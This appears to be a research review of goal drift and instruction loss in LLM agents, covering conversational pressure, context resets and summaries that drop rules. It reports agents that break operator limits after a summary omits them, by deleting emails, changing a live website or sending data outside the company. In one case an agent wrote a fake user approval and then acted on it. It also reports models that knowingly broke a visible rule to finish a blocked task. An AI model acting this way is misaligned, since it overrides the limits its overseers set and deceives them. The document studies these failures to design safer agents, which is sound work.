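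Self-verification had little chance to work because the models had to answer immediately with a letter, without writing out any reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about the thinking models that resisted planted errors in the running-sum task.

### Why deletion could hardly fail

After deletion, the model reads exactly the same prompt as in the clean baseline, and the scoring involves no random choice of words, so the gap must be zero. Truncation adds only the request to reset, so it tests whether that request does any harm when there is no history to ignore.

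The neutral summary and the factual reconstruction both omit which wrong option the user had pushed. The summary failed in three pairs and the reconstruction in two, and leftover pressure cannot have caused those failures. The new wording itself must have changed the models' answers.

Removing part of the history is more informative than removing all of it, because the result isn't guaranteed. Shnaidman removed the user's messages step by step from five pairs with large gaps, keeping the verbal reset at the end.

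| Messages removed | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.462 |
| The strongest | 0.408 |
| The two strongest | 0.278 |
| All three | 0.001 |

The last row again nearly recreates the clean baseline. More surprisingly, the row above it shows that one tentative suggestion, which the user then withdrew, was enough to leave 60% of the full gap. Cutting most of a harmful history can therefore leave most of the harm in place. Removing the strongest message, which was also the latest, helped least. That doesn't mean the tentative message was the most persuasive, since the strongest one had little left to add when the other two were still there.

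### The user's pressure and the model's own answers

The history in these experiments contains both the user's claims and the model's replies, and many of those replies are presumably wrong. The model may be giving way to the user or staying consistent with its earlier replies, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the two.

In one control, a neutral dialogue of the same length produced a gap of −0.007, so dilution does not explain the results. In another, a single earlier message said that "some people mention" the wrong option, and the model's scripted reply said only that it would rely on factual knowledge. The gap was 0.165, compared with 0.303 after full pressure. The model had never given the wrong answer here, so an effect more than half as large can arise without self-conditioning. When the message said that the option was wrong or unsupported, the gap was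 still 0.072.

Shnaidman also shuffled the letters of the answer options after the pressure. If Qwen2.5-1.5B had been copying its own single-letter replies, it would have kept choosing the old letter. On MMLU-Pro, it chose the old letter 12% of the time, about chance, and chose the same wrong answer under its new letter 60% of the time. This rules out literal copying as the main cause, but the model could still have been staying consistent with the answer its earlier letter stood for.

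A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones without any pressure from a user. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in "yes" or "no" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the log-odds of the second. The two versions of each conversation differed by one token, so that token must have caused any change. Some influence is reasonable, since a sport is more likely to be demanding than a game that isn't a sport. But the influence did not always favour consistency. For some questions, a "yes" made a second "yes" less likely, and in one model a different system prompt reversed the usual direction.

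Removing only the model's replies isolates their effect more directly. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real conversations. Another model judged that 14% of them wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user switched from one method of simplifying complex data to another, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced all the model's earlier replies with filler of the same length, and kept the user's messages. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. As with Shnaidman's deletion, this outcome was almost certain, because a model cannot carry over text that is not in its input. The result does show that the user's messages alone were not enough to cause these mistakes.

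### Asking a model to forget

One remedy in Shnaidman's experiment worked with the full history in place. Adding trusted evidence to the final message raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% and cut the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong option from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers. Even without pressure, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, answered only 76% of the TruthfulQA questions and 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Besides undoing the pressure, the evidence therefore gave the models answers they didn't know, which a restated goal usually cannot do.

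Newer models also have trouble ignoring text on request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) measures how well agents forget information when a user asks them to. With the whole conversation still in context, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 26.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 53.6. DeepSeek's higher score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse to answer. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to provide information it should have kept, it said that it did not have the information. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) compared telling a model to forget an exchange with excluding the stored exchange, and the model revealed fewer of the deleted answers after exclusion. Both papers measure whether a model discloses a fact. A model could withhold a fact that still affects its decisions, so these results are only indirect evidence about drift.

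Actual deletion can fail too if it removes the source of an idea but leaves text that came from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a user says "I live in Paris" in message 1, message 4 draws on this, and message 8 draws on message 4. The city can then appear in message 8 even if the model no longer sees message 1. The sliding window that helped in the running-sum task does not prevent this. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found the same problem in agents, where deleting the stored record changed nothing as long as the agent's answers, summaries and plans still contained the information.

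Suppose our coding agent reads a comment at step 35 suggesting edits to `payments`, and writes at step 45 that the folder needs converting. If the harness keeps only steps 41 to 80, it removes the comment, but the agent's plan is still in the context. Continued drift would therefore be only weak evidence against context pressure.

### Requirements that arrive in pieces

A model's conversation history can do harm even when nobody argues with the model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, a math problem about making snowballs became an opening question about how long it would take, followed by separate messages giving the rate, the target and the number that melt.

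All 15 models did worse when the original instruction was split across several messages than when they received it in one, by 39% on average. Joining the same pieces into one message brought performance back to 95% of the original level, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. This is not goal drift in the strict sense, because the models did not have the full goal at the start, but the mechanism may be similar. Models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on that attempt.

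Length is an unlikely cause, because in a smaller test GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

Laban and Hayashi also tried two kinds of reminder on four of the six tasks. A recap restated every requirement in one extra message at the end. With the other kind, each new message repeated all the requirements so far.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
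|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows compare a reset with a reminder. In both, the model's last message contains all the requirements, but only the fourth row also has the earlier conversation. The recap recovered about half of what the models had lost. The remaining shortfall, 17.9 points for GPT-4o mini and 14.3 for GPT-4o, is how much the history lowers performance when the task is fully stated. This may be an underestimate, because the models had several attempts in the piecemeal conversations and the simulation stopped as soon as one was right.

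Repeating the requirements at every turn helped less than a single recap at the end, possibly because the early repetitions were incomplete, so the model could keep making premature attempts that stayed in its context.

Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, preferably with all the requirements in one message. A new conversation also gives the model another try, and results vary widely between tries. For the same piecemeal instruction, scores differed by about 50 points between good and bad runs. If a model succeeds half the time and a user restarts only after failures, half the restarts will succeed even if the old history did no harm.

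Later work suggests that the model's own replies explain only part of the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was about the same whether the replacement was short or as long as the original, which again counts against length as the cause.

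The small average could hide a few replies that do serious harm. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations with clear losses and neutralized one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one change improved the final score. But the researchers tried about six changes per conversation, and if each had a 15% chance of helping by luck, at least one would help in 62% of conversations. To check this, they reran some Qwen3-14B conversations without edits and found that the edits produced a larger average gain than rerunning alone. So some individual replies matter, though the 63.7% figure probably overstates how often.

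In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to handle maths problems given in pieces as they handled complete ones. Afterwards the models reached 92–100% of their original single-message accuracy, so their ability is not the limit here.

### Resets that rebuild the task

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) tests a more elaborate reset on the same kind of piecemeal task. A second model, the analyzer, reads only the user's messages and writes a single description of the task. It then compares the earlier work with this description. If it finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the description, notes on any correct work, and the user's latest message.

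With GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, the reset beat the full history in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 points. The comparisons cover these models on four tasks and three sets of recorded conversations. They are not independent, because the same 191 problems appear in them up to nine times.

The researchers had also selected hard cases from the failures of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. Conversations that have already gone wrong are more likely to contain a harmful history, so a reset should help more on them than on ordinary ones. To check this, the researchers ran two tasks without selection, using GPT-5.4 mini. The reset still raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on database queries and from 83% to 92% on code, so selection does not explain the gain on these tasks.

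Most of the paper's other results come from single runs, which can mislead. In one run of a customer-service test, two other versions of the method scored 84.2% and 73.7% with GPT-5.4, but each averaged 47.4% over three runs.

Even a reliable gain does not measure the effect of deletion alone. On the unselected database queries, omitting the model's replies and keeping the user's messages raised accuracy to 69.2%, while joining the user's messages into one gave 63.6%. The full reset reached 75.7%, so the rewritten description probably helped by making the task clearer. In mathematics, the analyzer sometimes solved the problem itself. Its output contained the answer in 47% of cases, and the reset brought no gain in the others. Shnaidman's trusted evidence raises the same difficulty.

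The analyzer results also compare telling a model to ignore text with removing the text. When the analyzer could also read the assistant's replies while describing the task, accuracy on hard code problems fell from 53% to 11%, below the 16% the model achieved without any analysis. These figures come from single runs on about twenty problems. Telling the analyzer to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap, so the researchers removed the replies from its context.

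Deleting the history hurts performance when it contains information the agent needs. In a simulated telephone-support task, the results of the agent's tests appeared only in its own part of the conversation. Omitting that part reduced success from 68–79% to 0% for all three models, because the agents kept repeating the same checks. The safest version of the reset scored 7 to 12 points lower than the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can therefore fail after a reset because it lacks necessary facts, even if it has no preference for another goal.

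Deleting the history may achieve little if the history is only a distraction. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) moved programmers' side questions into separate conversations. This improved response quality by 2.5% across 30 scenarios.

### What a successful reset rules out

A successful reset counts against preference change. It also counts against lack of ability, provided the reset did not supply the answer.

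If deleting the history stops the drift, that is evidence against a changed preference only to the extent that such a preference could have survived the reset. In Shnaidman's experiment, the weights were fixed and there were no notes or altered files, so nothing could carry a new preference into the fresh context. Deletion worked there because of how models work, so its success is not evidence about their preferences. The result would be stronger evidence if an agent kept its notes and stopped drifting anyway.

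Even if a reset stops the drift, it doesn't show whether dilution, self-conditioning or context pressure caused it, because a reset removes the source of all three. In the conversation experiments, the evidence against dilution came from the neutral dialogue of equal length, not from deleting the history.

Adding two conditions to Shnaidman's experiment could help separate the remaining explanations. One would keep the user's three messages but replace the model's replies with correct answers. The other would keep the wrong replies but replace the user's messages with neutral requests to answer again. If the gap stayed near 0.303 in the first condition and disappeared in the second, the user's pressure would be the main cause. The reverse would suggest self-conditioning. If the gap shrank in both, the pressure and the model's answers would probably be reinforcing each other.

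## Experiments that replace the history with a summary

Summarization can stop an agent from drifting, but it can also make one break a rule. In three experiments from 2026, agents that had obeyed a rule often broke it after a summary left it out, but rarely or never broke it when the rule was back in the context. These results are the best evidence for instruction loss. They are weaker evidence on whether a summary can correct an agent that has already drifted, because most of these agents were still following their rules when the summary replaced their history.

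### How summarization works

The harness counts the tokens in the context as the agent works and requests a summary when the count reaches a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Some harnesses summarize much earlier. AWS's *Compaction* lists a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, or 15% of a one-million-token window.

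The harness then sends the history to a model with a prompt to summarize it. In OpenCode, the open-source coding agent that Salle and colleagues used, the summary is supposed to cover what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing and what comes next. It is also supposed to include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Developers can often write their own prompt. On Amazon's service, a custom prompt replaces the default one, so a developer who wants the summary to preserve rules has to include that instruction.

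Using a cheaper model than the agent's own to write the summary saves money but may worsen the agent's performance. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own.

OpenCode then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Other systems keep more of the history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* includes an option for applications that must keep recent turns, and an example in OpenAI's developer reference keeps the user's message word for word beside an encrypted summary. The same rule can therefore be kept in one product and lost in another, depending on which message contained it.

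Summaries are very short compared with the histories they replace. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several open-weight models summarize histories of 100,000 tokens, and the summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were only slightly shorter, at 300 to 670 tokens.

The position of a rule also affects whether a summary keeps it. In one set of agent logs, a model's summaries kept 36% of rules stated at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. When Wang and colleagues halved the length of the logs, the share kept from the start rose to 59%, while the share kept from the end barely changed. They think the model drops early rules more often because they are further from the summary request. If so, dilution in the model that writes the summary can cause instruction loss in the agent that reads it.

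Repeated summarization loses more rules. Each summary covers the previous one and whatever came after it, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone restates it. Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The first user message prohibits copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

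Part of that rise may come from which models wrote the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. At the lowest threshold, Codex summarized its work about 28 times per run and Opus about 5 times, so the thirtieth summaries probably come mostly from Codex, which leaves out the most rules.

### Why a summary is an ambiguous test

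Replacing the history with a summary changes several things at once. If the coding agent then stops editing `payments`, the cause could be the shorter context, a restated rule or the missing record of its earlier edits. Even neutral wording can shift a model's answers, as it did in Shnaidman's experiment on false claims.

The summary can also change the goal itself. Chen and colleagues, who developed Slipstream, describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent's edits broke the code. Omissions were much more common than such distortions, accounting for about 90% of the failures they found. In their coding tests, 88% of the errors first showed in the agent's behaviour within three steps, so a researcher can catch most of them by running the agent for a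 few steps after the summary.

### A two-by-two design

A researcher can find out which change matters by writing the summaries and varying the rule and the record of past behaviour independently. Suppose the user gave the rule about `payments` in the first message, which a summary replaces, and the task is in the system prompt, which remains. At step 80, after the agent has rewritten three files in the folder, the researcher copies the run four times and gives each copy a different summary.

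| | Record of the edits kept | Record of the edits left out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | "Do not edit `payments`. Shop pages converted. Three files in `payments` converted." | "Do not edit `payments`. Shop pages converted." |
| Rule left out | "Shop pages converted. Three files in `payments` converted." | "Shop pages converted." |

The copy with the rule but no record is close to a reset with the goal restated. If it still edits the folder, the agent may favour another goal or be responding to something outside the text, such as the half-converted files. If only the copy with both the rule and the record continues, self-conditioning is the likely cause, because the account of earlier edits leads the agent to keep editing despite a clear prohibition.

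The copy with neither the rule nor the record of earlier edits shows how often the agent edits `payments` when nothing in its context forbids it or sets an example. Editing `payments` would then be a sensible way to carry out the task, so a high rate is evidence of instruction loss, not of a new goal. Comparing this copy with the one that has the record but no rule shows how much the earlier edits add to that rate when the rule is absent.

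Suppose 5% of agents edit the folder when they have only the rule, 20% when they have both the rule and the record, 50% when they have neither, and 80% when they have only the record. In percentage points, the record seems to matter twice as much when the rule is missing, since it adds 30 points instead of 15. In log-odds, it adds about the same in both cases, 1.6 with the rule and 1.4 without it. Losing the rule adds 2.9 without the record and 2.8 with it, about twice the effect of the record.

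The four summaries should be the same length and leave out arguments from other people, and the files should be in the same state for each. The record should not include "five to go", because a list of remaining work is nearly an instruction. Since all four contexts are short, detecting dilution also requires a copy with the unsummarized history. If that copy keeps editing and both copies with the rule stop, dilution could be the cause, but so could pressure from arguments that the summaries left out.

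The experiments below cover only part of this design. They vary whether the rule is present, but they mostly start with agents that have not broken it, so the history contains no off-goal behavior to keep or remove.

### Violations after the rule disappears

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents nine office and software tasks, each with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless exchanges, the harness summarized the history, and a user then asked for something the rule prohibited, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, but did not execute the call.

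Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did each task three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table shows the four conditions without an attacker, with 189 runs each.

| Condition | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| History summarized | 30% |
| History summarized, rule protected | 0% |

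After summarization, the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. As the first row shows, agents without a rule did the prohibited thing almost half the time, because the requests were ordinary ones that only a company policy would forbid. An agent that loses such a rule may therefore just return to its usual behaviour, without having acquired a new goal.

The results for different kinds of rules fit this explanation. Summarization raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of rules that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points.

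Chen also used another model to judge whether each rule had survived summarization in runs from five of the models, including runs where an attacker tried to influence the summary. Violations occurred in none of the 90 runs where the rule survived, compared with 38% of the 315 runs where it was lost. This comparison alone does not prove that losing the rule caused the violations, because the models and tasks that lose more rules may differ in other ways.

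A more direct test used GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an unsummarized history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so their length cannot explain the difference. But 5,900 tokens is a short history for an agent, so this test does not rule out dilution over hundreds of steps.

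GLM-5.1's good result in the main experiment came largely from its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and ran each pairing 15 times on the company-specific rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summarizer drives the failures rather than the agent. But the agent also matters, since with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in only 33%.

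Chen forced the summaries to be short, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents break rules. In a separate test, tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of surviving rules from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarization had a larger effect, raising violations to 78% after four rounds.

Chen's harness protected a rule by storing it separately and inserting it word for word after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and prevented every violation in the main experiment. Agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when they read the full history, so the protection did not make them refuse too much. Inserting the rule after the summary also reminds the agent of it. When Chen put the rule in the system prompt, summarization caused no additional violations even without this protection.

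Restating a rule worked less well in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They asked an older open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". They summarized each session once, when it passed 100,000 tokens, and never gave permission to delete anything. The agent deleted no emails before the summary. Afterwards it deleted at least one in 30 of 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the summary left out the rule.

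When the first message after the summary repeated the rule, 13 of 100 continuations still included a deletion. In one, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. The summary may have introduced a competing goal as well as removing the rule. At least one summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails, and repeating the rule did not correct that description. The 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries, so a few badly worded summaries could account for many of the failures.

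### The same summary with and without the limits

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content of the summaries directly. The experiment placed agents in 16 simulated work settings, such as managing a mailbox or restoring a failed website. Each agent had a legitimate task and limits on how to do it, and could always finish safely by asking for approval or reporting a problem. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7, hy4-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 1,800 runs in total.

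The first 1,200 runs covered six settings and varied whether the task was urgent, whether a summary had removed the limits, and whether the agent had a tool it could use to break them. When the tool was available, agents broke the limits in 55% of runs where the summary had removed them and 9% of runs where they were still in the context. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the tool was available. Agents without the tool committed no violations because they had no way to do so.

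Ying and colleagues then ran each model five times in each of ten new settings. Every run included urgency and the dangerous tool. Violations occurred in 62% of the 250 runs without the limits and in none of the 250 with them. Finally, they compared three contexts in four of these settings, with 100 runs per context.

| What the agent read | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
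| Summary that kept the limits | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the limits | 87% |

The middle row comes from new runs, and the other two reuse earlier ones. The four settings had the highest violation rates of the ten, so 87% overstates the typical effect and 62% is a better estimate. The zeros are more reliable, although a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce 100 runs without a violation.

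In one example, an operator asked for a plan to return a failed website to an earlier version, and told the agent not to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to report this and wait for the person in charge of the release. Both summaries gave the objective as recovering the website and mentioned that a direct rollback was available, but only one included the operator's limits. The model hy4-preview asked for permission when it was given the summary with the limits, and changed the live site when it was given the other.

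This is strong evidence that losing a rule is enough to cause violations. No agent broke the limits when the summary stated them, whereas an agent that had come to favour another goal probably would have. But the agents' preferences had little opportunity to change. In the website example, the agent faced the decisive choice on its third turn. The results therefore cannot show that an agent that has drifted for hundreds of steps still favours its original goal.

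Instruction loss also fails to explain the 28 violations that occurred with the full history in the first 1,200 runs. The published totals imply that all 28 came from one setting, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own laboratory's resources. That setting produced 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined missing limits with a tool that the agent could use to break them, so the other 28 violations must have occurred with the limits in view.

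The totals for each model imply that, with the full history in this setting, DeepSeek and MiniMax broke the rule in all ten of their runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in eight, while the other two models never did. The permitted methods had failed, so the only way to obey was to report that the task was blocked. The three models that broke the rule evidently put finishing the task above a rule they could read. They may have had this preference from the start, since nothing suggests that it developed during the run.

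### Rules lost in realistic work

Salle and colleagues studied longer tasks, some lasting several hours, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Besides PaperBench and ProgramBench, they used PostTrainBench, where agents improve a small language model. They varied the context length that triggered a summary from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference to the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's or GPT-5.4's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, instead of about 0.60. Gemini's context rarely grew long enough to need a summary.

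An agent can score well on a benchmark even when a summary has dropped its rules. If it forgets what it has built, it can look at its files, but the files don't contain an instruction such as "do not use the internet". Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks are an easy test of summarization because most of what a summary loses is still on disk.

To see what happens when a user guides the work, the researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had summarized the conversation at least once. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force and checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries preserved 81% of the instructions, but the losses were uneven.

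| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone, such as a file outside the task | 36.8% |

Instructions about how to work and limits on what the agent could touch were each lost about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The rule about `payments` is a limit of this kind. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 39 instructions about how to work and fewer limits, but a second judging model found the same broad pattern.

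Salle and colleagues also tested whether agents broke the rules lost in summarization. On ProgramBench, they counted violations between consecutive summaries, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first summary. In the real sessions, they counted only instructions that became relevant again.

| Setting | Broken when the summary omitted the rule | Broken when the summary kept it |
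|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

In both settings, agents broke lost rules more often, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The effect was also far smaller than in the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues. In those experiments, the agent had a chance to take a prohibited action soon after the rule disappeared, whereas an agent in ordinary work may have no reason to take one for a long time. Agents often lose rules, but this does harm only when they then have an opportunity and a reason to break them.

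Summarization cannot explain every violation on ProgramBench either. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first summary. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex usually broke a rule after a summary had omitted it. But their summaries omitted most rules almost every time, so this timing is only weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

### Outdated information beside the current version

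An agent can act on outdated information even when its context contains the current version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state drift". It differs from agent drift because the error may concern any fact, and the agent may still be pursuing its original goal.

The first analysis used a memory test that puts every necessary fact in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two families classified 16 of those failures as cases where it relied on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. That is about 5% of all the questions, but it may be an overestimate because human reviewers put fewer failures in this category.

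Fan and colleagues then built a harder test from 234 conversations in which facts, rules and decisions change. For example, a change in a project's number of annotators might change how many outside workers it needs. With the full conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 15% of the 322 questions correctly. In 64% of cases, it gave the wrong answer that the researchers had designed to catch systems that don't keep track of the current situation.

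Length does not seem to be the main problem. The model got 13% right in conversations of about 3,000 tokens and 17% right in conversations of roughly 7,000 to 15,000. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose cases to defeat simple strategies, such as trusting the value mentioned most often.

Models were considerably more accurate with a record that marked old information as replaced. The researchers built a system, StateMem, that keeps a list of current facts and flags those that may need recalculating when another fact changes. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 36%. In a separate test, they asked models to write down the original value of each relevant fact, every revision and the current value before answering. Accuracy was 15 to 32 percentage points higher than when the models wrote general notes of the same maximum length.

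These tests measure answers to questions rather than actions, but the same problem could affect a summary of the coding agent's work. Suppose the user allows edits to `payments` at step 20 and withdraws permission at step 50. A summary that includes both messages contains the current rule, but the agent might still act on the earlier permission. The two-by-two design should count a rule as kept only if the summary makes clear which version applies. If the agent stops editing the folder when given such a summary, its earlier edits probably came from confusion about the rule rather than a new preference.

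## Observations of long-running agents in use

Developers who run agents for hours report that fresh contexts and well-timed reminders keep the agents working. One user also believes she lost many emails because a summary left out a rule. None of these reports includes a controlled comparison, so they can suggest that a remedy helped but rarely show why.

### Agents left alone for thirty hours

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which coding agents controlled a body on a small simulated island and were given no task. The main experiment ran thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents in Claude Code for 30 hours each. A persona file described each agent as curious and easily bored. Whenever an agent stopped, a program told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

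Cloos and colleagues found that even though Claude Code summarized the conversation when it grew too long, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Starting a new session every hour helped. They mention this in describing their setup and give no figures. All thirteen main runs had hourly resets, so readers cannot tell from them how much difference the resets made.

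Each reset deleted the conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and any stretch of idling. An idle agent sometimes answered repeated requests to continue with just a full stop each time. The agent kept its persona, notes and programs. Five minutes before each reset, it received an instruction to update its memory files. The next session's system prompt contained all the agent's notes on what it knew, plus a one-line summary of each event it had recorded.

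The researchers also restored the island every hour. One agent had thrown a ring into the ocean and had to do without it until the next session. An agent that stays on the same island for hours may run out of things to do, so restoring the island may explain part of the improvement.

Self-conditioning fits the idling well, since a run of one-character replies is an easy pattern to continue. Dilution of the persona is also possible. Instruction loss is less likely, because the persona was in the system prompt, which summarization normally leaves in place. The recovery is some evidence against preference change, because a new preference could have survived in the notes. But the notes were meant for events and techniques, so an agent that had come to prefer idling might not have recorded it. The idling also may not have been drift at all, since the agents were allowed to do whatever they wanted.

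Notes can carry a habit across resets. One agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a new shape. Another had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. After Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers than an unedited copy.

### Models that finish too early

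Some models start wrapping up their work early as they approach what they believe is their context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" in a March 2026 post about agents that build whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it so strongly that summarization alone was not enough. According to the post, the behavior can persist after summarization because the agent does not start fresh. Anthropic's harness instead started a new instance and gave it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

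Dilution does not easily explain this, because a summary shortens the context and should have restored some of the goal's influence. The summary may have described the work as nearly done, or the model may have inferred from its presence that it had already filled one context window. But the fresh instance also received a short account of the earlier work in place of a long history, so the reset may have worked better because the handover file listed what remained to be done. Anthropic does not compare the two texts.

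An agent with a fresh context can also stop too early. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier Anthropic work, describes new instances that saw existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project complete, apparently misled by the half-built application.

The March post says Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the tendency to end work too early, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour "was gone" and calls the context resets "dead weight". Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic summaries. Opus 4.5 had still needed its work divided into smaller jobs, but Claude Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without this.

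It still left gaps. In a music program, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and a separate testing agent had to point this out. Neither post gives a rate of early finishing for any model or covers models after Opus 4.6. The idle agents on the island ran on Opus 4.7, so a later model can still stop working in a long session. However, those agents had no project to finish, and no evidence links their idling to the context limit.

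The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suggests that the older model finished early because of a disposition in its weights that a filling context brought out, rather than a preference that changed during the run. A remedy can also become unnecessary when the model changes, so a report that context resets help applies only to the models tested.

After cutting back the harness radically, Anthropic's engineer could not match its earlier performance or tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then began removing one part at a time. This is closer to an experiment, but the post reports no repeated runs, which would be needed to distinguish a part's effect from chance.

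### Reminders just before a likely failure

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OpenDev, a harness that sends agents reminders just before likely mistakes. In one typical failure, an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit does so for a few turns, then quietly stops after about 20 tool calls. The developers say they saw such failures consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls.

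After each step, OpenDev checks for eight warning signs, such as the agent reading five files in a row without doing anything else, or giving up after an error. If it finds one, it adds a short message at the end of the context. It sends at most two reminders about unfinished items on the to-do list and three about an error, then accepts the agent's decision. Without such limits, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

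The developers attribute the failures to fading attention (the dilution explanation) and report that reminders fixed each type of failure. They don't give success rates or the number of runs. Self-conditioning could produce the same decline, because an agent that has skipped the tests a few times may continue the pattern of untested edits in its history.

Many of the reminders also do more than repeat a rule. One lists the unfinished item. Another is a notice that a file has changed since the agent last read it, with an instruction to read it again. The developers found such specific advice much more useful than "try again". An agent that recovers after this notice may have lacked the information. It may also have benefited from the interruption, as models did in the placebo comparisons, or have been about to recover anyway.

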